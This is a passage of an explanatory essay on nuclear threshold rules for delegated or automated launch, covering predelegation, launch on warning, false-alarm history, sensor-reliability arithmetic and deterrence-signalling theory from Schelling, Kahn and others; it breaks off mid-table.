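# Who sets the rules for delegated or automated nuclear launch, and how those rules are signalled

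## What a nuclear threshold rule is

A nuclear threshold rule is an instruction, set in advance, stating the conditions under which a country's forces may or must launch nuclear weapons without a new decision by its leader. The recipient may be a general, a submarine crew, a computer or an officer in a bunker. The United States had written instructions of this kind by 1957, and the Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter to carry out one of its own.

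The need for threshold rules starts with who may order a nuclear strike. In the United States only the president can, without having to consult anyone first. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this policy, known as sole authority, to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations explains that the policy is partly meant to keep a rogue commander or a mistake in a missile silo from starting a war. But if only one person has the authority, an enemy can target that person. Strategists use the term "decapitation" for an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who can order retaliation. If it succeeded, the missiles might survive with nobody authorized to fire them. An arrangement that works without the leader removes this advantage for the attacker, but it brings back the danger of a launch by mistake or without permission.

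Threshold rules can also serve as threats. Deterrence depends on credibility, which is how likely an adversary thinks the other side is to carry out its threat. A leader whose country has already been destroyed gains little by destroying another, so an attacker might expect that leader not to retaliate. A rule that removes the leader's choice is a form of tying hands, which means making a threat believable by making it damaging or impossible to back out later.

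### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders or prevents nuclear use. The American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Together they gather information on threats, send it to the president with advice on how to respond, and carry the president's decision to the forces.

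Knight-Boyle describes the response to an incoming missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations send the data to three command centers, where teams judge how confident they are that the attack is real. Officers then bring increasingly senior people into a conference; in a massive surprise attack they would probably add the president immediately. Ground radars can start to confirm the missiles' tracks about ten minutes after launch. The president picks a strike from a book of prepared options, asks planners for something else, or waits. To give an order, he proves his identity with a code printed on a card. The Pentagon's command center can then send the order as a short coded message within about a minute. Land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after their crews receive it and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and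 nobody can recall either kind once launched. Experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes for his part.

Missile crews have little say in whether a launch goes ahead. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch, so the missiles would still launch if the other three crews refused.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan separates decision-making (assessment, review and consultation) from force direction, which is carrying out the decision. A threshold rule moves much of the decision-making into peacetime, when officials weigh how to respond to a hypothetical attack.

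### Always and never

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without permission. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because many measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) illustrates the dilemma. Giving lower commanders the ability to fire speeds up the response, but leaves fewer people who could stop a bad decision from leading to a launch. Extra layers of approval slow the response and make a decapitation strike easier. The political scientist Scott Sagan concluded that meeting both demands is effectively "impossible", and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) repeats his judgment.

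"Never" covers both accidental and unauthorized use. Accidental use comes from mishandling or bad design. Unauthorized use is deliberate, as when an officer fires without permission, perhaps because enemy troops are about to overrun the position. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add tight civilian control to "always" and "never" as a third demand, and so call the problem a trilemma.

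The equipment reflects the same choice. Many weapons carry a permissive action link, a lock that delays anyone without the right code. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) distinguishes "fail-safe" forces, which cannot fire if they lose contact with headquarters, from "fail-deadly" forces, which still can. The paper also separates the ability to launch from the authority to do so. A British missile submarine carries everything its crew needs to launch, whatever their orders permit.

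Feaver and Geers point out that an officer who is to act under a threshold rule when all contact with the president is lost must already hold everything a legitimate order requires. That officer could therefore make an illegitimate order look genuine to everyone further down the chain of command.

### The seven parts of a rule

The following rule is invented, and short enough to take apart.

> While a presidential alert order is in force, the commander of the missile force may fire up to ten missiles at the attacker's military bases if seismic and radiation sensors have both registered at least two nuclear explosions on national territory and the commander has tried all three emergency channels for thirty minutes without reaching the president or any named successor. If the president or a successor comes back on any channel before launch, the commander must wait for orders. This authority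 lapses 72 hours after the alert order unless the president renews it.

The *trigger* is the condition that permits or sets off the launch once someone or something judges it met. Here it requires both explosions and silence, because a broken cable might cause the silence, and the president might survive the explosions and still be able to decide. By waiting for explosions instead of acting on radar warnings, the country risks losing missiles on the ground but prevents its commander from going to war over a radar fault.

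The *evidence required* is what the commander must have before treating the trigger as met. American warning teams follow a standard called dual phenomenology, under which they draw on two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand and detects 95 percent of real explosions. If the rule requires both sensors to agree, false alarms coincide on one day in a million, but the pair confirms only about 90 percent of real explosions. If the rule accepts either sensor, 99.75 percent of real explosions are detected, but there is a false alarm about one day in 500. These figures assume that the sensors fail independently, but a shared software fault or a competent hacker could fool both at once.

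The rule also specifies *who or what receives authority*. If it authorizes only one general, it fails if that general dies along with the president. Authorizing forty colonels instead means the rule will probably survive the attack, but it also gives forty people the means to start a war.

The *permitted response* in this invented rule is ten missiles aimed at bases. The rule uses "may" because "must" would leave the commander no lawful way to hold back. The sensors show that bombs went off, but the rule doesn't explain how the commander should establish who sent them. Feaver and Geers expect such problems because drafters have to guess what a leader would want in situations they can barely imagine. Officers need some latitude to handle those situations, but civilians fear giving them wide latitude over nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers find the case for advance authority much stronger for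 defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles for shooting down bombers, which are useful only for a very short time and would explode mostly over the defender's own or allied territory.

*Activation* is the separate decision to switch a rule on, in this case the alert order. Narang argues that every nuclear state cedes the ability to launch at some point, and that the question is when. Arceneaux classifies states by this timing. States with delegative control hand the ability over in peacetime, those with conditional control do so early in a crisis, and those with assertive control do so late in one. Waiting for a crisis keeps the peacetime risk low, but an adversary who sees the preparations may take them for the start of an attack.

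An *override* is a way to stop a launch after the trigger has been met. In the invented rule, it is the president's voice on an emergency channel, and it works only until the missiles leave. An enemy who can imitate that voice can also use the override to make the commander delay the launch.

The last part is *expiry*. A time limit keeps a crisis measure from becoming permanent, but it can also let the order lapse when it is most needed. If an assassin kills the president on the first day and the bombs fall on the fourth, nobody may have renewed the order. Feaver and Geers raise the related problem of returning authority to civilians. In theory, it returns as soon as reliable contact is restored, but they think this would be hard to arrange in a fast-moving crisis.

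### How much a human still decides

Real arrangements differ most in how much judgment they leave to a person once an attack seems to have begun.

| Arrangement | How it works | What a human still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Decision after attack | The leader waits for the explosions, then chooses | Whether to fire, when, and at what |
| Launch on warning | Forces launch after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands | The leader decides within minutes, on sensor reports |
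| Predelegation | Before any crisis, the leader gives named commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances | The commander judges whether those circumstances have arisen, and whether to fire |
| Semi-automated launch | Machines test the conditions and pass authority to a human | Someone activates the system; the person who receives authority can still decline |
| Automated launch | A machine launches once its trigger is met | Design and activation, plus an override if the builders included one |

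Launch on warning, in its American form, is not strictly a threshold rule, because the president still has to give the order. It belongs on the scale because it leaves so little time for that decision. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, explains that the country wanted the option so that it could respond before an attack destroyed most of its forces, its command system and perhaps the president. He still considers the system risky enough to propose a delayed response instead. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 illustrates this risk. A satellite warning system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the odds of a real attack to be even and reported a malfunction. A government could turn launch on warning into a true threshold rule by telling commanders to fire on such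 a report without asking for approval.

Predelegation is one of three ways to cope with the death of a president. Another is the legal line of succession, which Feaver and Geers consider too slow for a nuclear war; few of the people on it would know the war plans. The third is to let command pass automatically down the military ranks, which could leave several people acting as president at once as communications fail and recover. Predelegation, which means giving commanders advance instructions of the kind President Eisenhower approved in the 1950s, keeps the commander's act legal and costs almost nothing, but it depends entirely on the commander's integrity.

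In semi-automated launch, the machine makes the judgment and a person can veto it. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) puts Perimeter in this category. The veto's value depends on how the person uses it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green cite the American Patriot air-defense crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The crews had the final say on firing, but they trusted a radar system that was wrong. This is automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine that is usually right. The parallel is loose because the Patriot crews were fighting a conventional war, but an officer in a bunker with no working link to the outside would have even less information to check the machine against.

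The Patriot case matters for the "human in the loop" principle, which says that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because Patriot had humans in the loop. In a weaker arrangement, the human is "on the loop", supervising a machine that acts unless someone stops it.

Automated launch removes the veto, though people still design the system and turn it on. It does not require modern AI, since a computer following fixed if-then rules would be enough. Horowitz and colleagues note that such programs have worked in nuclear operations for decades. They are reliable in predictable settings but often poor in novel ones, and a nuclear war would be very novel. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that systems that learn from data have a further problem, because there is hardly any data from real nuclear war to train them on.

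### Who writes the rule

A threshold rule settles the launch decision in advance, so much of the power over a launch lies with whoever set the rule. In every real case, it therefore matters who drafted the rule, who approved it, who knew of it, and who could change it or switch it off.

Knight-Boyle explains most of how ordinary American strike plans are made. The White House starts the process, and a working group from the Pentagon, the Joint Staff and the departments of State and Energy usually drafts the president's guidance. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions, planners choose targets and weapons, and lawyers review the options. The guidance is secret, but the Pentagon must by law give Congress an unclassified description of it. Each new president can keep or replace the guidance.

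Rules for launching without the president have been less public. Feaver and Geers note that presidential delegations of authority are supposed to appear in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, and that the nuclear ones never did. Some of the secrecy has a military reason, since an enemy who knows a rule's exact terms can look for a way around them. Knowing only that the rule exists may still deter an enemy.

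## Theory: what a rule adds to deterrence and where the trigger should be set

A threshold rule can make nuclear war less likely by discouraging decapitation strikes, or more likely if its trigger fires when nobody has attacked. This section uses simple arithmetic to show when the benefit is large, how large the danger can get, and which details of the trigger matter most. Figures without a named source are illustrative.

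### What the attacker weighs

Suppose a country is considering a first strike. It gains G if nobody strikes back and loses L if the victim retaliates. Call the chance of retaliation, as the attacker estimates it, p. On average the strike is then worth (1 − p) × G − p × L. If leaving things alone is worth zero, the attacker does better to hold back whenever

p > G / (G + L)

If an attacker gains 10 (G) when there is no retaliation and loses 90 (L) when there is, the probability of retaliation (p) must exceed 0.10 to deter the attack. Nuclear retaliation does so much damage that a fairly small chance of it should be enough to deter.

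Now suppose the victim would retaliate with probability p = 0.6 if its leaders survived, but an attack on the capital would cut p to 0.05. The attacker expects to lose 50 if the leaders survive and to gain 5 if it can kill them first. A threshold rule could remove that opportunity without restoring p to 0.6. Even if the rule raised p only to 0.25, the attacker would expect to lose 15. The drafters can therefore deter an attack even with a strict trigger that sometimes fails after a real one. But p is the attacker's own estimate, so a rule the attacker doesn't know about won't change it.

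The rule adds much less if the country keeps missile submarines at sea, because they can stay hidden while a successor takes charge and sends an order. If decapitation would reduce p only from 0.6 to 0.5, the attacker expects to lose 40 even without a rule, and a rule that raised p to 0.58 wouldn't change its decision. Land-based missiles may be hard to destroy too. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American missiles in silos survive a first strike.

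Horowitz and colleagues expect the countries that most doubt their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation, which fits the inequality. They also suggest that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people control them, a motive unrelated to p.

The inequality assumes that the attacker loses nothing by waiting, which may be untrue in a crisis. If a leader expects to lose 20 by waiting, perhaps because the other side looks ready to strike first, p must exceed (10 + 20) / 100, or 0.30, so a rule that works one time in four would no longer be enough.

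An unreliable trigger also makes waiting dangerous for the attacker. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the rule will fire at it for no reason. Its expected loss from waiting is then 4.5, and the required p rises from 0.10 to 0.145. Lindsay (2019) makes the same argument without algebra in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, saying that a target has little reason to comply with a threat if it might be struck anyway.

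### How far to believe an alarm

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good sensor will mostly give false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a billion such days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would catch 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. So when the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is 990 out of about 101,000, or 1 percent. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

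(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

With a second sensor of the same quality that fails independently of the first, both would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but they would give false alarms on the same day only about ten times in the billion days. An alarm from both would be real about 99 percent of the time, which is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology.

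Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, estimated that radar would confirm a satellite report of a launch between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after the launch happened. Soviet land-based missiles took up to 30 minutes to arrive, so the president could wait for radar and still have about 13.5 minutes to decide, even with a late confirmation and a slow launch. If the missiles came from a submarine near the coast, the president would have at most two and a half minutes after radar confirmation, and possibly none.

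The 99 percent figure also depends on the sensors failing independently. A single fault, such as a software error or a stray test signal, could set off both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the chance of this is 1 in 100,000 each day, it adds 10,000 false alarms over the billion days. Only 980 of roughly 11,000 joint alarms, or about 9 percent, are then real.

In this example, the shared fault produces a thousand times as many false alarms as coincidence does, so improving either sensor separately hardly helps. Adding a third sensor doesn't help either if the same fault can affect it. To get back to 98 percent, engineers would have to reduce the shared fault to one day in 100 million, or about once in 270,000 years, which is too rare for any test program to confirm.

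An enemy can also create a shared fault on purpose. Lindsay distinguishes spoofing, which makes sensors report an attack that isn't happening, from blinding, which hides a real one. His remedies include intelligence from unrelated sources and sensors that work on different principles. Falcone and colleagues think a major nuclear power would be more likely to hide a real attack, while a terrorist group or a smaller state might fake one to start a war between others.

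They also worry about machine learning in warning systems, particularly if operators see only a verdict and can't check the raw data. Such a system will nearly always report "no attack" and be right, which encourages automation bias. Even a program that always answered "no attack" would be right on 999,999 days in a million.

### What past alarms would have done to a mechanical trigger

The American and Soviet false alarms of 1979 to 1983 show how shared faults arise. The table gives the likely result if each alarm had reached a machine set to launch on any report of an attack.

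| Date | What went wrong | Machine reads the command-post display | Machine reads satellite reports alone | Machine requires satellites and radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | Simulated attack on the live display | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| March 6, 1980 | Satellite test data sent as real | Probably launch | Probably launch | No launch |
| March 15, 1980 | Soviet training launch seemed to threaten North America | Possibly launch | Possibly launch | Possibly launch |
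| June 3 and 6, 1980 | Faulty chip in the equipment that sent warnings | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| September 26, 1983 | Soviet satellite system reported five missiles | Launch | Launch | No launch |

The 1979 alarm began at the headquarters of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. Press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that test software had somehow sent a simulated Soviet attack to the live display, and that NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in an account attached to Odom's memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way while working satellites and radars showed none. Officers at two other command centers noticed discrepancies within a minute.

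Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the alarm was false, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off. Robert Gates, who had served on the White House staff, later wrote in a memoir that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from calling Carter. A machine set to launch when the display showed an attack would have done so long before that.

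Brown told Carter that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Four months later, warning systems treated test data as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on March 5 a radar computer treated a simulated target as real. On March 6, a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as real because a switch was in the wrong position. Staff recognized both errors at once, partly because they knew that tests were under way. The March 6 case shows that a machine could still make such errors if it bypassed the display and read satellite reports directly.

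On March 15, the Soviet Union did fire four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands, as part of troop training. Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the range of possible paths for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The mistake was in the estimate of where the missile was going, so requiring satellites and radar to agree would not have helped, since both could have correctly confirmed the launch.

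Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the June alarms for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly checked its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On June 3, a faulty chip began turning some of the zeros into twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine missiles, and then more. Later, the Pentagon's command center also received a report of submarine missiles. A machine set to launch once two command posts had reported an attack would have counted this as confirmation, although both reports came through the same broken equipment. The officers disbelieved the reports because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing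 different attacks. The error returned on June 6, while NORAD was trying to trace its source.

Strategic Air Command already had a fixed rule for a step short of launch. Its duty officer was under instructions to alert the bomber crews at any sign of a missile attack, so on both days the crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Afterwards, the command told the officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the crews, under most conditions. People had caught the machines' errors, a check that an automated launch would remove, so Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to war.

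The Soviet alarm of September 1983, which Stanislav Petrov dismissed, came from the sensors. His orders were to report the warning to his superiors, and the Arms Control Association notes that he later described his refusal as a breach of protocol. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radar showed nothing unusual.

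*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) points out that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed the protocol. Its programmers could have included his reasoning, for instance by setting a minimum of 50 incoming missiles, but an enemy could then try to decapitate the government with 40. Petrov's job was to report attacks, not to launch missiles, so his superiors could still have stopped a war if he had passed the warning on. A system that launched automatically on satellite data alone would have removed both Petrov and his superiors from the decision.

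These cases are a small part of the total. Between January 1979 and June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences on American sensor readings and another 147 on possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, but none reached the level that brings in the president.

Using NORAD figures for a longer period, Marsh counted six threat assessment conferences in six years. She concluded that if the United States launched on a single sensor's warning, the average time until an accidental war might be as little as a year. She called this a lower bound because a false alarm would have to last long enough to convince the president. An automated launch would not require the president to be convinced. But Marsh treated all six conferences as false alarms of the same kind, and at least one of them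 concerned real missiles.

The problem continued after repairs. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's auditors at GAO judged the 1979 and June 1980 failures preventable but warned that false signs of a launch could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions." In 1985, GAO found that false events were still occurring.

### Weighing a false launch against a missed attack

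Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that an attack is real. Let M be the extra harm from holding fire during a real attack, compared with launching, and F the harm from launching when there is no attack. Launching does less harm on average only if q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, which means

q > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack is as bad as a false launch, q must exceed 0.5 to justify a launch. If a missed attack is a tenth as bad, q must exceed 0.91. The alarm in the earlier example, with q at 0.09, would justify a launch only if a missed attack were more than ten times as bad as a false launch.

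*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) similarly weighs possible losses to decide when to issue a warning, using Pearl Harbor as its example. In that model, warning of an attack on Oahu has a low expected loss even though the attack seems improbable, because missing a real one would be so damaging. A nuclear launch is a much bigger step than a warning and cannot be reversed, so the same reasoning requires far stronger evidence for a launch.

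People disagree most about M. One view is that M is close to zero and no alarm justifies a launch, because deterrence has failed once the enemy's missiles are on their way. Launching then cannot save the cities they are about to hit, and it will kill millions of people who had no part in the decision. The opposing view is that retaliation might destroy weapons the attacker has kept in reserve, and that a country that waits may have little left to fire. The National Security Archive reports that American military planners found it wholly unacceptable to base their strategy on absorbing a Soviet attack before retaliating.

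Falcone and colleagues develop Winnefeld's delayed response to try to make waiting less risky. Under their proposal, a president who receives a warning could order an attack for later and cancel it if the warning proved false. The forces could still carry out the order if the president died in the meantime. The delayed order is therefore a kind of threshold rule, and the president's silence is part of its trigger. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could exploit this by faking an attack convincingly enough to provoke the order and then cutting the president's communications.

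Whoever drafts a rule in peacetime also has to consider its value as a threat. A rule that binds the leader can keep p high, but it commits the country to a launch that the leader might later consider pointless. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how many attacks it prevents and how many false launches it causes.

In the sensor example, if an automated launch system is always active and requires both sensors, the shared fault will set it off about once in 270 years. Real attacks come about once in 2,700 years. If a false launch is as bad as an attack, the rule does more harm than good unless attacks would be at least about eleven times as frequent without it. A country whose only missiles depend on one vulnerable leader might believe that, but it is much less plausible for a country with submarines at sea.

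The danger grows if the adversary also automates its launch. Marsh describes a model by Bereanu in which each side's warning system triggers its launch system, whose missiles then set off the other side's warning system. A fault on either side can start the exchange, so the risk doubles if the two systems are equally reliable. The side that fires second is responding to a correct warning, because the missiles coming toward it are real. Marsh objected that the American warning and launch computers were separate and that people made the decisions in between. That objection would not apply if both sides had automated their launches.

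A stricter trigger is the most promising way to improve the balance. Suppose the drafter adds a condition that sensors must detect nuclear explosions on national territory. Suppose also that these sensors detect 90 percent of real attacks, give false alarms on one day in 10,000 and share no faults with the rest of the system. The chance that the rule works after a real attack falls by a tenth, while false launches drop from once in 270 years to once in 2.7 million years. Deterrence may need only a modest p, so this is a very good trade. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly combined conditions in a similar way, though people who write such rules don't necessarily choose cautious triggers.

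The benefit disappears if reports of nuclear detonations pass through the same equipment as the missile warnings. According to GAO, the NORAD computer that received the simulated attack in 1979 also processed detonation reports.

### Switching the rule on only in a crisis

Keeping the rule active for only ten days a year cuts the risk of a false launch with the two-sensor trigger from about 1 in 270 a year to 1 in 10,000. But all of the remaining risk occurs on days when people are expecting an attack.

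Suppose the chance of an attack on a crisis day is one in a thousand instead of one in a million. With the same sensors, the joint alarm would then be real 99 percent of the time instead of 9 percent. An officer who would be right to dismiss it in a quiet month would have good reason to believe it in a crisis.

That officer could still be badly wrong. Frightened leaders may overestimate the danger, and if the true chance of an attack is one in 100,000, an alarm would be real only about half the time. Faults may also become more common, as both sides put their forces on alert and hackers have more reason to interfere. If the shared fault becomes ten times as frequent, the yearly risk of a false launch returns to 1 in 1,000.

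The real alarms partly support this concern. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early doubt about the November 1979 warning to low tension at the time, although the National Security Archive describes relations as already worsening. The Archive also relays Scott Sagan's argument that the outcome could have been more dangerous if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation. Petrov's case is a partial counterexample. He doubted his alarm even though, as RFE/RL recounts, it came only weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. But this is a single case, and another officer might have followed orders.

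This matters most for semi-automated launch, in which a person can still decline to fire. If the system is active only in crises, that person will already expect an attack. Requiring leaders to switch the rule on is also a weaker safeguard if they do so because of a missile warning. A single fault could then produce the warning that leads them to activate the rule and also meet its trigger, launching the missiles.

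## Theory: how a state makes others believe its rule

To deter an attack with a threshold rule, a government must persuade a hostile government that the rule exists, that it is active and that nobody will stop the launch at the last moment. The hostile government has good reason to doubt this, because claiming to have such a rule is much easier and safer than having one.

### Giving up the choice

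The central idea is that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of his own freedom. The economist Thomas Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he realized this in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose.

Suppose a buyer tells a seller that $300,000 is her final offer. She may be lying, so the seller can hold out for more. But if she can prove that she cannot pay more, the seller has to accept or lose the sale.

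The introduction to Reiter's *Untied Hands* (2025) describes how Schelling applied this to nuclear strategy. In 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. Carrying out that threat would have been suicidal, so an enemy could expect the president to give up an ally's territory instead. Schelling proposed leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" when the time came to carry out the threat. A threshold rule does this by settling the decision in peacetime.

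### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat that is certain to be carried out can still be a bad one to make. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) shows why with a small game. Suppose the adversary gains 1 if it defies the threat and goes unpunished, and loses 9 if it is punished. By the inequality in the previous section, it will comply if the chance of punishment, p, is more than one in ten.

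The country making the threat gains 1 if the adversary complies and loses Y if it has to punish. Schelling adds a probability f that the threat fails for reasons unrelated to its size, perhaps because the message got lost or the adversary is a fanatic. On average the threat is then worth

(1 − f) − f × p × Y

If f is 0.05 and Y is 99, a threat of certain punishment is worth −4, so making no threat would be better. If p is 0.11, the threat is worth about +0.4, and it still deters any adversary who understands it. The same reasoning applies to accidents. Schelling's example is a watchdog whose readiness to bite trespassers also makes it more likely to bite innocent passersby.

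An automated launch system that never failed would have a p of 1, far more than deterrence needs in this example. Predelegation gives a smaller p because the commander might decide not to launch.

But leaders can't create a small probability p just by announcing it. Schelling points out that a leader who says he "may" act admits that he has kept the choice, and the adversary will expect him to choose safety. The uncertainty has to come from something the leader doesn't fully control, such as a false alarm, a panicking officer or a limited war that escalates. Schelling called this the "threat that leaves something to chance."

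Such a threat usually requires doing something dangerous. Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and won't slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the driver until the car speeds up, but once it speeds up, both may die before the hitchhiker can comply. If an adversary defies such a threat and no war follows, the threat remains credible, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next round safe.

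Activating a threshold rule during a crisis would work in much the same way. Both countries would then face a risk of false launch, which the adversary could end by backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore suggest that fear of an accident could make an automated threat more effective. An article in War on the Rocks argues that with AI-enabled warfare, the risks of this tactic outweigh any likely bargaining gain. Reiter concludes that states never deliberately create a risk of accidental war to win concessions, and that fear of such a war has almost never produced concessions.

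### Kahn's doomsday machine

In 1960, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the research organization RAND, described an extreme form of automatic threat in a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a $10 billion device that could destroy all human life, perhaps placed thousands of feet underground to protect it from attack. Hundreds of sensors around the United States would report to a computer, which would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory.

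According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. Apart from the risk of coding errors, he thought the Doomsday Machine looked like the ideal way to deter a direct attack. But he rejected it because it was not controllable enough. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene. He did not think that giving leaders the final decision would solve the problem, because he doubted that any Western government would spend billions to give a few people that power over everybody else.

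Kahn also expected the machine to provoke an adversary more than almost anything short of an attack. He had worried that a colonel would hear of the idea and write an official requirement for it, but everyone he asked found it unacceptable. He thought most decision-makers would sooner surrender or accept a large risk of surprise attack than build the machine.

Kahn's less famous "Homicide Pact Machine" is closer to a real automated launch system than his Doomsday Machine. It would make the two countries destroy each other automatically if either attacked. Kahn thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form, though officials disliked it less because the enemy's weapons, rather than their own, would kill their people. He considered it dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

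Stanley Kubrick borrowed the doomsday machine for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, as Kahn's former colleague Daniel Ellsberg recounts in an excerpt published by WTTW. Schelling advised Kubrick on the script. In the film, the Soviet leader has installed a machine but hasn't yet announced it, so it can't deter other governments. A rogue American commander then sends bombers without the president's permission, which even an earlier announcement might not have prevented. Because nobody can override the machine, a single explosion sets it off, even though the American government did not choose to attack.

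### Tying hands and sinking costs

Leaders have less drastic ways to make a threat believable. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) sorts them by when the leader incurs the cost. A leader who ties his hands incurs it later, and only if he backs down. Fearon's example is audience costs, the punishment that voters or other domestic groups inflict on a leader who breaks his word. A leader who sinks costs incurs them in advance, for instance by mobilizing troops. He can't recover the money whether or not he fights, so spending it doesn't change his incentives to fight, but it does show how much he cares about the dispute.

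In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He concludes that they should generally prefer to tie their hands where they can, even though this makes it harder to back down and raises the risk of war. Slantchev argues that the two kinds of signal are hard to separate in practice, because military moves both cost money and make it harder to back down.

A *public law* establishing a threshold rule is a weak sunk-cost signal because a state spends little to pass it. It ties a leader's hands if citizens or allies would punish the leader for ignoring it. But after a successful decapitation strike the leader is dead and many of the voters may be too, so fear of political punishment can't bring about the retaliation. The law can still matter because surviving officers can learn from it that launching is lawful, or that it is their duty.

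A *costly system* of buried command posts, sensors and radio links can show that a government is serious, but only if the system is expensive to imitate. Suppose a real one costs $10 billion. A government that fears decapitation would pay up to $20 billion, while one that only wants to look dangerous would pay up to $5 billion. An adversary who sees the $10 billion being spent can tell which government it faces. If a convincing imitation costs $1 billion, either government would pay for it, and the adversary can't tell them apart. The spending also doesn't show whether the leader has given up control. A machine that launches by itself leaves the leader almost no choice, whereas a bunker with an officer inside still depends on that officer.

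In a demonstration, a government might feed simulated explosions into the system and let it launch an unarmed missile. Foreign governments could confirm the launch by radar, and perhaps confirm through spies that no human ordered it. They still wouldn't know whether the system would control armed missiles afterwards, or whether someone had a hidden switch to disable it.

A *private message* creates fewer audience costs, because the public doesn't know about the threat and can't punish the leader for abandoning it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite earlier research showing that private threats can still add credibility. They also note that governments hate to be seen giving in. A private threat helps here because it lets the adversary back down quietly.

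Reiter thinks the emphasis on tying hands misdescribes what governments do. He argues that they prefer sinking costs because they want to be able to stay out of "the wrong war", and that they tie their hands as little as possible when they do it at all. He also concludes that the Soviet Perimeter system did not give computers the power to start a nuclear war. If he is right, an adversary should be skeptical of any government that says it has handed the decision to a machine.

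### When the adversary can't see the commitment

A commitment cannot deter an adversary who cannot see it. Game theorists have shown that it may fail even when the adversary can see it fairly well, as the following game illustrates.

A state first decides whether to adopt a threshold rule, and its adversary then decides whether to attack. The adversary's payoffs come from the decapitation example in the previous section, where a rule turned an expected gain of 5 into an expected loss of 15. Adopting the rule lowers the state's payoff by 1, which accounts for the expense and the risk of a false launch. Retaliating brings the state no benefit. Each cell lists the state's payoff first, then the adversary's.

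| | Adversary holds back | Adversary attacks |
|---|---|---|
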